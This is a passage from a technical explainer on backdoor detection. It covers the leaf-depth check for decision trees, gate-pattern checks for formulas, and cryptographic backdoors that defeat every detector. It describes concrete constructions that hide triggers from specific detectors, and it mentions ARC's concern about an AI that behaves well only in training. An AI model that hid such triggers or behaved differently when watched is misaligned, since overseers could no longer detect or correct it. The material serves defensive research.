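The voting detector takes a lot of computation. In the example with d = 100, one verdict takes 2,700 rounds of learning and 54 million runs of the program. With a PAC learner, the bank could train the substitutes in advance and reuse them, because their training doesn't involve the suspect application, but it would still have to run hundreds of them on every application. The depth check for decision trees takes about as much computation as evaluating the tree once. For a large neural network, even one round of training takes a lot of computation, so a practical defender would have to approximate the voting detector.

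Relearning can also reproduce the fault. The AI system that ARC worries about, which behaves well only in training, would develop this behavior through ordinary training, without an attacker. New models trained on its outputs may develop the same behavior for the same reasons, and they would then agree with the suspect model in the vote. The voting detector also relies on small samples missing a randomly chosen trigger, but the inputs on which such a system misbehaves wouldn't be random draws. Replacing the model with a more typical function nearby, as the Boltzmann strategy does, may not help. ARC worries that many methods that favor simple or general solutions would favor this behavior too.

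## Checking leaf depth in a decision tree

If the bank's program is a decision tree, the bank doesn't have to relearn anything. The number of tests on the path to a leaf determines how many inputs reach it, so an exception that affects very few inputs needs a long path, which the trigger must follow. Christiano and colleagues used this to design a detector that measures only the depth of the leaf the suspect input reaches.

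### The rule

The detector takes the tree, the input, the maximum number of leaves s that a tree in the class may have, and the failure probability δ. Inputs come from the uniform distribution, so each feature is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability.

1. Follow the suspect input from the root to its leaf.
2. Count the different features that the path tests. This number, k, is the depth.
3. Reject if 2⁻ᵏ ≤ δ/s. Otherwise accept.

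A leaf at depth k receives a share 2⁻ᵏ of all inputs. The detector rejects an input if its leaf's share is at most δ/s, which happens when k is at least log₂(s/δ). Doubling s, the permitted number of leaves, or halving δ raises this cutoff by only one level.

The backdoored loan program has 66 leaves. If s is 66 and δ is 1%, then δ/s is 1/6,600 and the detector rejects any application that reaches depth 13 or more. The secret application goes through 64 tests, well past that threshold, so the detector rejects it. Ordinary applicants with too little income enter the same chain of tests, but most of them leave it within the first few tests because they don't match the secret combination. Only one application in 4,096 reaches depth 13.

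The detector doesn't use the program's output, any other input, or a clean copy of the program, and it takes about as long as evaluating the tree once.

Counting different features, rather than tests, prevents false alarms caused by repeated tests. Suppose a program with no backdoor tests income 13 times in a row before it denies an application. Half of all applicants reach that leaf, because repeating the test excludes nobody else. A detector that counted every test would estimate that only one in 8,192 applicants reaches the leaf, and would reject all who do. The attacker chooses the original function f, so they could pick such a program to cause these false alarms.

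### Why the trigger's path must be long

The theorem states that the detector wins the game with probability at least 1 − δ if ε is below δ²/s². Let L be the set of inputs that reach the same leaf of f as the trigger x*, and let L* be the corresponding set for the backdoored tree f*.

1. Call a leaf small if it receives at most a share δ/s of all inputs. Since f has at most s leaves, its small leaves together receive at most s · δ/s = δ. A random input therefore reaches a small leaf of f with probability at most δ. This applies to ordinary inputs and also to the trigger, because the referee draws x* at random after the attacker has chosen f.
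2. All inputs in L get the same output from f as the trigger does, and all inputs in L* get the same output from f* as the trigger does. For a valid backdoor these two outputs differ. So f and f* disagree on every input that is in both L and L*, and this overlap has a share of at most ε.
3. Suppose the trigger's path tests k features in f and k* features in f*. An input is in the overlap if it matches the trigger on all of these, which are at most k + k* different features. For uniform inputs, the overlap's share is therefore at least 2⁻ᵏ · 2⁻ᵏ*, the product of the shares of L and L*. This product is thus at most ε.
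4. With probability at least 1 − δ, the trigger's leaf in f is not small, so L has a share above δ/s. The share of L* is then less than ε divided by δ/s. Because ε is below δ²/s², this is less than δ/s, and the detector rejects.

The detector thus has at most a δ probability each of raising a false alarm and of missing the trigger. The input is the trigger in half of the games, so the detector wins with probability at least 1 − δ. If s is polynomial in n, then δ²/s² is an inverse polynomial, and the class is efficiently defendable for uniform inputs. When features depend on each other, the overlap can be much smaller than the product in step 3, and the proof fails.

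The proof holds however the attacker arranges the tests. A backdoor is hard to hide in a tree because all applications that reach the same leaf get the same output. If the attacker shortens the path to the trigger's leaf, more applications reach that leaf and get the wrong decision too.

### A worked example

For trees on 64 features with at most 1,024 leaves and δ = 1/64, δ/s is 2⁻⁶ · 2⁻¹⁰ = 2⁻¹⁶, so the detector rejects when the leaf's depth is 16 or more. The theorem applies when ε is below 2⁻³², about one in 4.3 billion.

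Suppose the original program is a complete tree of depth 9. Every application goes through nine tests and ends in one of 512 leaves, so the detector accepts every application. To plant a backdoor, the seller replaces the trigger's leaf with a chain of 24 tests, like the one in the loan program, on features that the path has not yet tested. The trigger now reaches a leaf at depth 33, the tree has 536 leaves, and the two programs disagree on a fraction 2⁻³³ of inputs.

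The seller can also make the chain shorter or longer:

| Tests added | Depth at the trigger | Leaves | Random tests to hit the change once, on average | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | 518 | 33,000 | accept |
| 7 | 16 | 519 | 66,000 | reject |
| 24 | 33 | 536 | 8.6 billion | reject |
| 55 | 64 | 567 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | reject |

A determined bank could run the model on 8.6 billion random inputs, which would take about two and a half hours at a million runs a second. But it would have billions of outputs, one of them wrong, and no clean copy to compare them with. With 55 tests added to the tree, random testing is infeasible, while the depth check only has to follow a path of 64 tests.

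With only six added tests, the detector accepts the trigger. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the two programs now disagree on one input in 33,000, far more than the theorem allows. Ordinary testing could find a change this common. If the bank ran 100,000 random applications and knew the right decisions, it would have about a 95% chance of finding an error.

For chains like these, the detector catches any change that affects a share of 2⁻¹⁶ or less, which is better than the theorem guarantees. The theorem requires a much smaller ε because the attacker can also rearrange the tree, and two fairly shallow leaves, one from each tree, can have a tiny overlap. Suppose f approves only applications with "yes" for each of the first 15 features, and the referee draws one of these applications as the trigger. The seller builds a tree that first compares features 16 to 30 with the trigger's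 answers. If all 15 match, it denies the application. At any mismatch, it continues with a copy of f.

This f* has 241 leaves, and the trigger's leaf is at depth 15 in both trees, so the detector accepts. The trees disagree only on inputs that match the trigger on all 30 features, about one input in a billion. If ε were below 2⁻³², the two depths would have to add up to at least 33, so a trigger at depth 15 in f would be at depth 18 or more in f*. Even with the larger ε, this attack works only if the referee draws one of the few applications that f approves, which happens about once in 33,000 games.

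### False alarms and misses

Programs without a backdoor can also have rules for rare cases, and the detector rejects inputs that fall under these rules. Suppose the first seven tests in a tree single out the one applicant in 128 who wants an unusual kind of business loan, and nine further features decide each of these cases. The tree has 519 leaves, and every application for such a loan ends at depth 16. The detector rejects all of these applications, whether the program approves or denies them. A bank with 100,000 applications a year would get about 780 false alarms. No tree with 1,024 leaves can cause more than about 1,560 a year at that bank.

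These alarms affect the same kind of applicant every time. The detector uses no random numbers, so running it again gives the same result. A reviewer can read the 16 conditions off the path, but a long path shows only that the decision rests on a rule that applies to very few people, not whether that rule is legitimate.

The bank can lower δ without extra computation. If δ is one in a million, the cutoff moves from depth 16 to depth 30, the business loans pass, and the bank can expect at most one false alarm in ten years. But the theorem then requires ε to be below about 10⁻¹⁸. The seller in the worked example could add a chain of 20 tests without triggering an alarm, which would change about one decision in 540 million.

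The detector can also miss a trigger that falls in a rare case of the original program. Suppose the tree with 536 leaves is the original f, and the referee draws an application that reaches the leaf at depth 33. The seller can create f* by replacing the chain with the plain leaf at depth 9. The trigger's path in f* is then as long as every other path, so the detector accepts it. The chance of such a draw here is 2⁻³³, and in general the trigger lands in a small leaf of f with probability at most δ.

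### How the check compares with learning

Christiano and colleagues describe the depth check as faster than any learning algorithm could be for these trees. The trees were already defendable without it, because they can be learned with queries, where the learner chooses the inputs. Servedio's 2025 survey, *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, describes a suitable algorithm that Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour published in 1993. It treats a function as a weighted sum of parities, each recording whether an odd number of features in some set are 1. For a tree with s leaves, the absolute values of the weights add up to at most s, so a limited number of large weights determine most of the tree's behavior. The algorithm finds these weights by querying the function, in time polynomial in n, s and the inverse of the permitted error.

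The depth check is hard to compare with a learner because it uses no examples. Christiano and colleagues therefore count each example as about one evaluation of the tree. A tree with 1,024 leaves can test the same ten features on every path and assign an arbitrary decision to each of the 1,024 combinations. A learner can only guess the decisions for combinations it hasn't seen, and on average it gets half of them wrong. To reach an error rate of 1%, it needs at least 1,004 evaluations, even if it chooses the inputs itself. With random examples, which often repeat a combination, it needs about 4,000. These numbers grow in proportion to the number of leaves, while the depth check always takes about one evaluation.

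The advantage is smaller if the bank checks many applications with the same program. When ε is below 2⁻³², a single substitute learned in advance is enough. Each application would then take one run of the program and one run of the substitute, which is not much more computation than the depth check takes.

Learning the substitute may still take a lot of computing time, especially from random examples alone. According to *On Learning and Testing Decision Tree* (2021), (s log n)/error uniform random examples are enough to find a good tree, up to a constant factor. That is about 600,000 examples for 1,024 leaves, 64 features and an error rate of 1%, but the running time given in the paper grows faster than any polynomial.

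*Open Problem* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why a polynomial-time algorithm that uses only random examples would be hard to find. One is a proof that algorithms that rely only on averages over the examples need at least n^Ω(log s) averages to learn trees with s leaves, where n is the number of features. The other is that a polynomial-time algorithm would also solve the famous open problem of learning functions that depend on only log n of the n features. With 64 features, such a function could depend on six of them and output 1 when an odd number of the six are 1. Knowing any five of the six doesn't help predict the output, so the learner can't find them one at a time, and there are about 75 million possible sets of six.

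Queries make this problem much easier. The learner takes two inputs with different outputs and, in the first input, changes half of the features on which they differ to match the second. If the output changes, it continues with the changed half, and otherwise with the other half. With 64 features, about six queries are enough to find one that matters.

A proof that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn small trees from uniform random examples would make these trees a natural class that is easy to defend but hard to learn in this sense. Christiano and colleagues call finding such a class a central challenge. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (Vardi, 2026) comes close. Learning with errors (LWE) is the problem of distinguishing slightly noisy linear equations from random ones, and much of modern encryption is based on it. If LWE is as hard as a common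 strong assumption says, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn trees with at most n leaves from random examples under all input distributions. Vardi proves this by showing that a successful learner could decrypt messages. The inputs in the proof are encoded ciphertexts, which are far from uniform, and Vardi lists the uniform case as an open question.

The depth check is fast, but its guarantee covers only rarer backdoors than the voting detector's does. If the detector rejects whenever a leaf's share is at most some cutoff t, the same proof shows that the false-alarm rate is at most st and the miss rate is at most sε/t. The sum of these bounds is smallest when t is √ε, which makes the failure probability at most s√ε. For learning and voting with unlimited computing time, the corresponding bound is 15dε, where d is the VC dimension. Trees with 1,024 leaves on 64 features can compute fewer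 than 2⁹²⁰⁰ different functions, so d is below 9,200. Guaranteeing a failure probability of at most 1/64 requires ε to be below about one in 9 million for the voting detector and below one in 4.3 billion for the depth check.

Learning also handles legitimate rare cases better than the depth check, given enough data. Among 600,000 random applications, about nine would reach each of the business-loan leaves. A good substitute would learn those decisions and agree with the program, whereas the depth check rejects every business loan no matter how much data the bank has. Servedio describes how algorithms that learn an OR of several ANDs use rarity differently: a uniform random input rarely satisfies a long AND, so the learner can ignore the long ones and still be accurate on almost all inputs. The depth check instead looks for inputs that satisfy such a long list of conditions.

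The two methods also give the bank different evidence. If a substitute denies an application that the program approved, the bank learns what a similar program would normally decide. A long path shows which conditions led to this decision, but not what the normal decision would be. The depth check also avoids the risk that retraining reproduces the fault. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues hope that mechanistic defenses can catch an AI system that behaves well only in training. The system's internal process for concluding that it is in training might be active on the trigger and inactive on most random inputs, much like the last tests in the seller's chain.

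## Building a similar check for other model classes

The proof for the depth check uses only a few properties of decision trees. A defender who wants a mechanistic defense for another model class can look for a measurement with the same properties.

### What the tree proof needs

Let r(f, x) be a number between 0 and 1 that the defender reads off from how f computes its output on x, with small values for unusual computations. In the tree check, r is the share of inputs that reach the same leaf as x. The proof needs three things:

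1. Small values are rare on ordinary inputs. For every f in the class and every cutoff t, at most a share st of inputs has r(f, x) ≤ t, where s is polynomial in n. For trees, s is the number of leaves.
2. A trigger forces a small value. If f* is a valid backdoored version of f, then r(f, x*) · r(f*, x*) ≤ ε.
3. The defender can compute r quickly.

By the same argument as for trees, a detector that rejects when r is at most δ/s wins with probability at least 1 − δ if ε is below δ²/s².

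A choice of r can easily meet some of these requirements and miss another. If r is the probability of the input x, it is tiny for every trigger, but under the uniform distribution it is also tiny for every ordinary input. If r is always 1, the check raises no false alarms but also detects no triggers.

The third requirement rules out some useful measurements. For example, a defender might want to know whether a pattern in the suspect input forces a neural network's output regardless of the rest. Wurm splits the search for such patterns into guessing a pattern and checking that it works on every input. A runtime defender doesn't have to guess, because the suspect input contains the pattern. But the check is still as hard as certifying that a range of inputs all get the same answer.

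The tree check extends easily to features that are independent but not evenly split. The share of a leaf is then the product of the frequencies of the answers on its path. If 60% of applicants have sufficient income and 10% have defaulted, a leaf for applicants who meet both conditions has a share of 6%. The bank can estimate these frequencies from random applications. The overlap of two leaves that both contain the trigger is still at least the product of their shares, so the proof holds.

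It also holds for trees that test parities, such as whether an odd number of x₁, x₅ and x₉ are 1, but the detector must count independent tests instead of different features. If a path tests the parity of x₁ and x₂, of x₂ and x₃, and of x₁ and x₃, the first two answers determine the third, so the path has two independent tests. If inputs are uniform, a leaf with k independent tests contains a 2⁻ᵏ share of them. Two leaves with k and k* independent tests that both contain the trigger have at most k + k* independent tests between them, so their overlap contains at least a 2⁻ᵏ · 2⁻ᵏ* share of the inputs, as before.

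Parity tests can make a tree much smaller. A tree that reports whether an odd number of 64 features are 1 needs 2⁶⁴ leaves if it tests one feature at a time, but only two if it can test the parity directly. Kushilevitz and Mansour's algorithm also learns these larger classes of trees from queries, so the classes were already defendable under the uniform distribution, and the check only makes defending them faster.

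### Correlated features

Christiano and colleagues suspect that a similar approach would work for other natural classes of piecewise constant functions, perhaps even when inputs aren't uniformly distributed. Such a function divides the inputs into regions and gives one output for each region, as a decision tree does with its leaves. However, a small example that is not from their paper shows that measuring a region's share of the inputs isn't enough when features depend on each other.

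Each input consists of a bit a and 32 pairs of bits, 65 features in all. Half the time, a is 0 and every pair is 11. Otherwise a is 1, and each pair is 10 or 01 with equal probability, independently of the others. The original function f outputs a, so it is a tree with one test and two leaves.

Suppose the referee draws a trigger with a = 1, so one bit of each pair is 1. The attacker builds f* as a chain of 32 tests, one for each pair, and each test checks the bit that is 1 in the trigger. f* outputs 0 if all 32 of these bits are 1, and 1 otherwise.

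When a is 0, all the bits in the pairs are 1, so f* correctly outputs 0. When a is 1, the 32 bits are all 1 only if every pair matches the trigger. So f* is wrong only on the trigger, which gives a disagreement rate of 2⁻³³, about one in 8.6 billion. With uniform inputs, the depth check would be guaranteed to work at this rate for trees with up to 1,024 leaves and δ = 1/64.

But the trigger ends up in the same leaf of f* as every input with a = 0, and this leaf holds just over half of all inputs, so a detector that measures the leaf's share would not reject the trigger. The trigger's leaf in f also holds half of all inputs. The product of the two shares is therefore about 1/4, but the leaves' overlap is only 2⁻³³, so the second requirement fails.

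When the trigger has a = 0, the attacker has no valid move, because that one input makes up half the distribution. The leaf-share detector therefore scores 75%, the same as a detector that always accepts.

Counting the tests on the path, instead of measuring the leaf's share, would catch this trigger. But in another game, the attacker could use the same chain of 32 tests as the original function. Every input with a = 0 would then go through all 32 tests, so the detector would reject half of all ordinary inputs.

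This example defeats one way of measuring rarity, but other defenses can still work. A learner that favors short trees would quickly find the rule "output a", which disagrees with f* on the trigger. The detector could also combine the leaf with one more feature, measuring the share of inputs that reach the leaf and agree with the suspect input on a. For the trigger, this share is 2⁻³³. Since the relevant feature isn't known in advance, the detector checks every feature and rejects the input if any share is at most a cutoff t. A tree with s leaves and n features has at most 2ns combinations of a leaf and a feature value, so the false-alarm rate is at most 2nst.

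This improved check works for any input distribution if the original program decides the trigger's case with a single test. Then the inputs that reach the trigger's leaf in f* and agree with the trigger on the tested feature are exactly the overlap, whose share is at most ε. If the original program needs j tests, the detector can get the same guarantee by trying every set of j features, but with 65 features and ten tests there are about 180 billion sets to try.

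### Votes of several trees

Practitioners often combine the votes of many trees. Each tree sends the input to one of its leaves, so one could apply the depth check to every tree separately. An attacker can get around this by spreading the backdoor over trees that are all shallow.

Suppose the original rule approves everyone with sufficient income, x₁ = 1, and the trigger is one specific application with x₁ = 0. The attacker uses 64 trees with one test each. The first tree casts 63 votes for approval if income is sufficient. Each of the others tests one of the remaining 63 features and casts one vote if its value matches the trigger. The program approves an application that gets at least 63 votes. An applicant with sufficient income always gets enough votes, and an applicant without it gets enough only if all 63 other features match. If inputs are uniform, the program disagrees with the original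 rule on a fraction 2⁻⁶⁴ of them, but every leaf in every tree holds half of all inputs.

The defender could instead look at the total number of votes, which is more informative than the combination of leaves that the input reaches. Each combination in this example belongs to a single application, so ordinary inputs would look as rare as the trigger. Applications with low income usually get about 32 votes in total and the others about 95, while only two of the 2⁶⁴ possible applications get exactly 63. A check for unusual totals would catch this trigger, but a different attacker could avoid this check by using trees with more tests and arranging the votes differently.

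Votes of one-test trees are also efficiently learnable, by linear programming, so the bank can defend this class by learning. The example shows only that a measurement may work for one tree but not for a sum of trees.

### Classes that are defendable but hard to learn

The requirements are easiest to meet when a function's description lists the function's exceptions. Christiano and colleagues build a class of such functions from the 2ⁿ random functions that are easy to defend but hard to learn.

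Each of these functions has an n-bit key K. To compute the output on x, the function joins K and x into one string and looks that string up in the random oracle. Every combination of key and input gives a different string, so the outputs are independent coin tosses.

When n = 64 and inputs are uniform, the chance that two given functions differ on at most a quarter of inputs is at most exp(−2⁶¹), by Hoeffding's inequality. There are fewer than 2¹²⁷ pairs of functions, so almost certainly no pair is this close. The attacker then has no valid f* for any ε up to 1/4. Christiano and colleagues prove a similar bound for any fixed distribution if ε is small enough compared with δ/n.

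A learner fails because, without the key, random examples of a function give it no information about the function's outputs on other inputs. There are 2⁶⁴ keys, and looking up answers for one key gives no information about any other. The learner still fails with the 1.5ⁿ steps that the paper's proof allows, about 190 billion for n = 64.

A fixed table of random bits could replace the oracle, but for n = 64 the table would need 2¹²⁸ entries. The natural substitute is a pseudorandom function. A short program can compute it from a key, but no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish its outputs from coin tosses. Cryptographers can build pseudorandom functions from any one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that pseudorandom functions can replace the random ones, assuming only that one-way functions exist.

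The proof doesn't carry over directly, because two keys of a pseudorandom function may give nearly the same function. Suppose a key has a second part, z, and the function flips its output at x = z. An outsider would need about 2ⁿ attempts to find z, so the outputs still look random. But two keys that differ only in z give functions that differ on just two inputs, and the attacker can use one as the backdoored version of the other.

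For uniform inputs, a short construction avoids this problem. It uses a cryptographic commitment, a string c computed from the key K and some random bits. The string determines K, but no efficient algorithm can learn anything about K from it. On inputs that start with 0, the function outputs the pseudorandom bit for K. On inputs that start with 1, the rest of the input selects some bits of c, and the function outputs their parity.

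Two different strings give different parities for half of the selections, so functions with different strings disagree on at least a quarter of all inputs. Functions with the same string have the same K, so they are identical. The attacker therefore never has a valid move when ε is below 1/4. A learner can work out c from the examples, but c doesn't help it predict the pseudorandom half of the outputs. This doesn't prove the full conjecture, because an attacker who can choose D could restrict it to inputs that start with 0, where the outputs don't depend on the parities.

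In all these classes, the defender wins because the attacker cannot build a valid f*. Christiano and colleagues change this by adding one exception to each random function. The description of a function in the new class consists of the key, one special input and the output on that input. The attacker can now always build a valid f* by keeping the key and making the trigger the special input. If f already had an exception at another input, f and f* may differ on two inputs, so ε must be at least 2/2ⁿ.

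The attacker can't change the key, because that would change about half of all outputs. So f* must have the same key as f and can differ from it only at their two special inputs. The random trigger must then be the special input of f*, unless it happens to be f's own. As with the indicator functions, the detector first has to check that the special input in the description isn't common under D. It then compares the suspect input with that special input and rejects if they match. Learning the class is still infeasible.

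The detector works only if the attacker has to write the function in a form that states the special input. In a class that allows different programs with the same outputs, such as Boolean formulas, the attacker could choose one that doesn't state it.

### Unusual patterns at the gates of a formula

A formula has no path to follow, but each two-input AND or OR gate receives one of four patterns (00, 01, 10 or 11), and some may be rare. A detector could compute the pattern at every gate for the suspect input and reject if any of them is rare at its gate on random inputs. A formula with g gates has at most 4g patterns across its gates. If the detector counts a pattern as rare when at most δ/(4g) of random inputs produce it at that gate, its false-alarm rate is at most δ, so the first requirement holds.

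This check works on the backdoored loan formula, which uses an OR gate to join the normal rule and a conjunction of 64 terms. On the trigger, the normal rule outputs 0 and the conjunction outputs 1. No other application produces this pair of values at the gate, so the pair occurs for a fraction 2⁻⁶⁴ of all applications.

Thomas Read found a formula that hides its trigger from this check, and Christiano and colleagues include it in their paper. For four features, the original function is f = x₄x₃, where writing two features next to each other means AND. The backdoored function, with ∨ for OR, is

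f* = ((x₁ ∨ x₄x₂)x₂ ∨ x₄x₃)x₃.

Multiplying out the inner bracket gives x₁x₂ ∨ x₄x₂, since x₂ AND x₂ is just x₂. The whole formula then becomes x₁x₂x₃ ∨ x₄x₂x₃ ∨ x₄x₃. The middle term is redundant, because whenever it is 1 the last term is 1 too. So

f* = x₁x₂x₃ ∨ x₄x₃.

This differs from f only when x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 1 and x₄ is 0, so the trigger is 1110. At each of the six gates in the original form of f*, the trigger produces a common pattern:

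| Gate | Pattern on the trigger | Share of inputs with that pattern | Share of the gate's rarest pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = x₄ AND x₂ | 01 | 4/16 | 4/16 |
| B = x₁ OR A | 10 | 6/16 | 2/16 |
| C = B AND x₂ | 11 | 6/16 | 2/16 |
| D = x₄ AND x₃ | 01 | 4/16 | 4/16 |
| E = C OR D | 10 | 4/16 | 2/16 |
| Output = E AND x₃ | 11 | 5/16 | 3/16 |

The same construction works for any number of features n. The formula starts with x₁. For each feature xⱼ from x₂ to xₙ₋₁, it takes the OR of the running value with xₙxⱼ, then the AND of that result with xⱼ. The result is equivalent to x₁x₂…xₙ₋₁ ∨ xₙxₙ₋₁ and differs from f = xₙxₙ₋₁ only on the input 11…10. With 64 features, the disagreement rate is 2⁻⁶⁴, but every gate still receives each of the four patterns on at least 1/8 of inputs, so no reasonable cutoff would catch the trigger.

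The formula does this by using the same gates for two purposes. When xₙ is 1, the running value after each step is the latest feature, which is 0 or 1 equally often. When xₙ is 0, the running value is 1 only if all the features so far are 1. The rare case therefore produces the same local patterns as a common case.

A detector could also compare parts of the formula that don't meet at a gate. The combination "output 1 and xₙ = 0" occurs only on the trigger, so checking every pair of values in the formula would catch it. The number of pairs grows only with the square of the formula's length. But no one has proved that every trigger produces a rare pair, and an attacker might be able to design one that shows up only in combinations of three or more values.

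### Rewriting the formula first

Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defense for formulas might rewrite the formula before looking for rare patterns. In Read's example, multiplying out the brackets brings back the conjunction x₁x₂…xₙ₋₁. This conjunction is 1 on the trigger but on only one in 2ⁿ⁻¹ random inputs, so the gate check now rejects the trigger. The hard part is deciding how to rewrite an arbitrary formula.

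Multiplying everything out into an OR of ANDs would produce formulas that are far too long. For example, a formula can compute whether an odd number of 64 features are 1 by repeatedly splitting the features into halves, which takes 4,096 occurrences of the features. As an OR of ANDs, the same function needs 2⁶³ terms, each true on only one input. Even if the defender could store this formula, every input with output 1 would make an extremely rare term true, so the detector would have to reject half of all inputs or set its cutoff so low that it never rejected anything.

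The detector also can't try many rewritings of a program and reject an input if any of them produces a rare pattern. If an honest program f approves an application x, the formula "f OR the input is x" has the same outputs as f, but its OR gate receives the pattern 11 only on x. If f denies x, "f AND the input is not x" has the same effect. Every input therefore produces a rare pattern under some rewriting, so the detector would reject everything. The defender needs a rule that exposes exceptions the attacker has hidden without creating new ones.

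The ideal rule would turn all formulas for the same function into one standard form, so the attacker would gain nothing from choosing how to write f*. But a fast rule of this kind would also give a fast way to solve the satisfiability problem, which asks whether any input makes a formula output 1. One could rewrite the formula and compare the result with the standard form of the function that always outputs 0. Satisfiability is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time rule would prove that P equals NP, which few computer scientists believe.

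A practical rule could simplify only some formulas, and the attacker, who knows the rule, would look for one it doesn't simplify enough. Christiano and colleagues don't propose a specific rule. A proof that one works would have to show that, for every possible f, a trigger leaves a rare pattern in the rewritten f* and ordinary inputs seldom leave such a pattern.

### Branching programs

A branching program is like a decision tree, except that branches can join again. Read's function causes problems for branching programs too, although they may seem the easiest class to try next because each input still follows a single path.

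The program keeps a running value, which is 0 or 1, and reads the features x₂ to xₙ₋₁ in turn. If the feature is 0, the running value becomes 0. If the feature is 1 and the running value is 1, it stays 1. If the feature is 1 and the running value is 0, the program reads xₙ and copies it. This needs at most three nodes for each feature.

On the trigger, the running value is 1 throughout, so the program never reads xₙ. More than a quarter of all inputs have running value 1 after any given feature, because this happens whenever xₙ and that feature are both 1. The trigger therefore reaches only nodes that many other inputs reach and ends at a common output, so measuring how many inputs reach each node doesn't reveal it.

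The whole path is rare, since only inputs whose first n − 1 features are all 1 follow it. But in a branching program, rare paths can be normal. A program that computes the parity of 64 features needs only two nodes for each feature, and each of the 2⁶⁴ inputs follows its own path. A check that rejects long or rare paths would reject all of them. A tree with s leaves has only s paths, so most inputs must follow common ones. When branches can join, the number of paths can be exponential in the size of the program, and the first requirement fails.

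A general defense for branching programs could also be used on Boolean circuits of logarithmic depth. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that branching programs of polynomial length, with only five nodes at each level, can compute every function that these circuits can. His proof gives an efficient way to convert a circuit into such a program, so a defender with an efficient check for these narrow programs could convert a suspect circuit and check the result.

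### The question of shallow circuits

The depth of a circuit is the largest number of gates between an input and the output. Christiano and colleagues ask whether polynomial-size circuits with logarithmic depth and at most two inputs per gate are efficiently defendable, under reasonable assumptions about which computational problems are hard. For example, if the depth is 3 log₂ n, where n is the number of features, a circuit with 64 features has a depth of 18.

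These circuits compute the same functions as polynomial-size formulas. Writing out a circuit of depth d as a formula takes at most 2ᵈ occurrences of the features, which is polynomial when d is logarithmic. Conversely, one can always rebalance a long, thin formula such as Read's to logarithmic depth. A positive answer would therefore provide a defense for formulas, which the gate check failed to do.

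The attacker usually has a valid move in this class. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (2026) shows that adding at most 2t + 2 gates is enough to override a circuit's output whenever t chosen features match a pattern. The new circuit's depth is at most one more than the larger of the old depth and 2 + ⌈log₂ t⌉. A trigger that fixes all 64 features therefore needs at most 130 extra gates, and at most one extra level if the circuit already has eight. So, unlike with the random functions, a defender can't expect to win by accepting everything. The gate check would catch this simple override, because the part that matches the pattern is almost always 0, but the attacker can also use more elaborate circuits such as Read's.

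Learning can't provide the defense if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed that an efficient PAC learner for logarithmic-depth circuits could compute discrete cube roots, a problem related to breaking RSA encryption. Their result covers learning from random examples, but letting the defender choose inputs doesn't help either. Servedio describes a result by Moni Naor and Omer Reingold, who built pseudorandom functions from circuits with only five layers of majority gates, assuming that certain large numbers are hard to factor. No efficient algorithm can learn these functions, even with uniform inputs and freely chosen queries. The functions belong to the logarithmic-depth class because majority gates can be built from logarithmic-depth circuits.

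The evidence no longer depends on a few special assumptions. In *Pseudorandom Functions in NC1 from LWE/LPN/CDH*, Ding, Jain and Komargodski (2026) built pseudorandom functions computable by logarithmic-depth circuits (NC¹) from three standard problems: learning with errors, the related problem of learning parity with noise, and the computational Diffie–Hellman problem, which comes from key exchange.

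Earlier general constructions were too deep. In the classic one, the input chooses a path through a tree, and at each level the program computes a new secret string from the previous one. With enough levels, the circuit becomes deeper than a constant times log n. Ding and colleagues shrink the secret string to the square root of its length at each level. This halves the logarithm of the length, so each level needs about half the depth of the one before. The depths add up to log n · (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …), which is at most 2 log n, up to a constant factor. Short strings near the bottom of the tree are easier to guess, so the proof needs a separate argument to show that the outputs still look random.

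Even much simpler circuits may be hard to learn. *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (2021) considers depth-three circuits whose gates can have any number of inputs. If a certain kind of pseudorandom generator exists, no efficient algorithm can predict the outputs of such circuits noticeably better than guessing, even on uniformly random inputs. A logarithmic-depth circuit of two-input gates can replace each large gate, so these circuits also belong to the class.

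The learning results rule out one general method of defending shallow circuits, but a mechanistic defense might still work. Random functions with one listed exception are just as hard to learn, yet the defender needs only a single comparison. If a mechanistic defense did work, shallow circuits would be the natural class that Christiano and colleagues are looking for, easy to defend but hard to learn. Their impossibility proof for general circuits doesn't rule this out, because it lets the attacker use circuits of any depth.

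No answer for shallow circuits, from human researchers or from AI systems, appears to have been published by early December 2026.

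## When a model can hide how it computes

The gate check fails on Read's formula, but a better rule for rewriting formulas might fix it. For general Boolean circuits, no rule will work if two cryptographic assumptions hold. Christiano and colleagues proved that, under these assumptions, an attacker can build a backdoored circuit that defeats every polynomial-time detector, mechanistic or black-box, even when the detector is given the trigger.

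### Two tools from cryptography

The attacker needs obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it behaves the same but nobody can feasibly work out how it operates. An indistinguishability obfuscator is an efficient randomized algorithm that does this for circuits. If two circuits have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient algorithm can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. For example, x₁ AND NOT x₂ is equivalent to a longer formula that handles x₃ = 1 and x₃ = 0 as separate cases. If the programmer pads the shorter formula with idle gates to match the longer one's size and obfuscates both, no efficient algorithm can tell the results apart.

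A rule that rewrote all circuits for the same function into one standard form would be a perfect obfuscator, but, as with formulas, no fast rule probably exists. An indistinguishability obfuscator uses randomness to come close to this. Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai constructed one in 2021 from well-studied hardness assumptions, but it is very slow. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) calls backdoors that rely on obfuscation "far from practical".

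The guarantee doesn't cover circuits that behave differently, and a backdoored program behaves differently from the original on the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues had already pointed out that obfuscation alone is too weak to make a backdoor undetectable. The attacker therefore also needs a puncturable pseudorandom function.

A pseudorandom function is puncturable if the owner of its key can make a second key that works on every input except one. Someone with only this punctured key can do no better than guess the output on the missing input.

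The classic tree construction of pseudorandom functions has this property. The key is a random string at the root, and a generator turns each string into two new ones, one for the answer 0 and one for 1. With three features, the input 101 follows the branches 1, 0 and 1, and the output is the first bit of the string at the end. To puncture the key at 101, the owner gives away the strings at nodes 0, 11 and 100 instead of the root. Anyone can compute the outputs for the other seven inputs from these strings, but the string for 101 comes from node 10, which the owner keeps secret. With 64 features, the punctured key consists of 64 strings. The generator exists if one-way functions exist.

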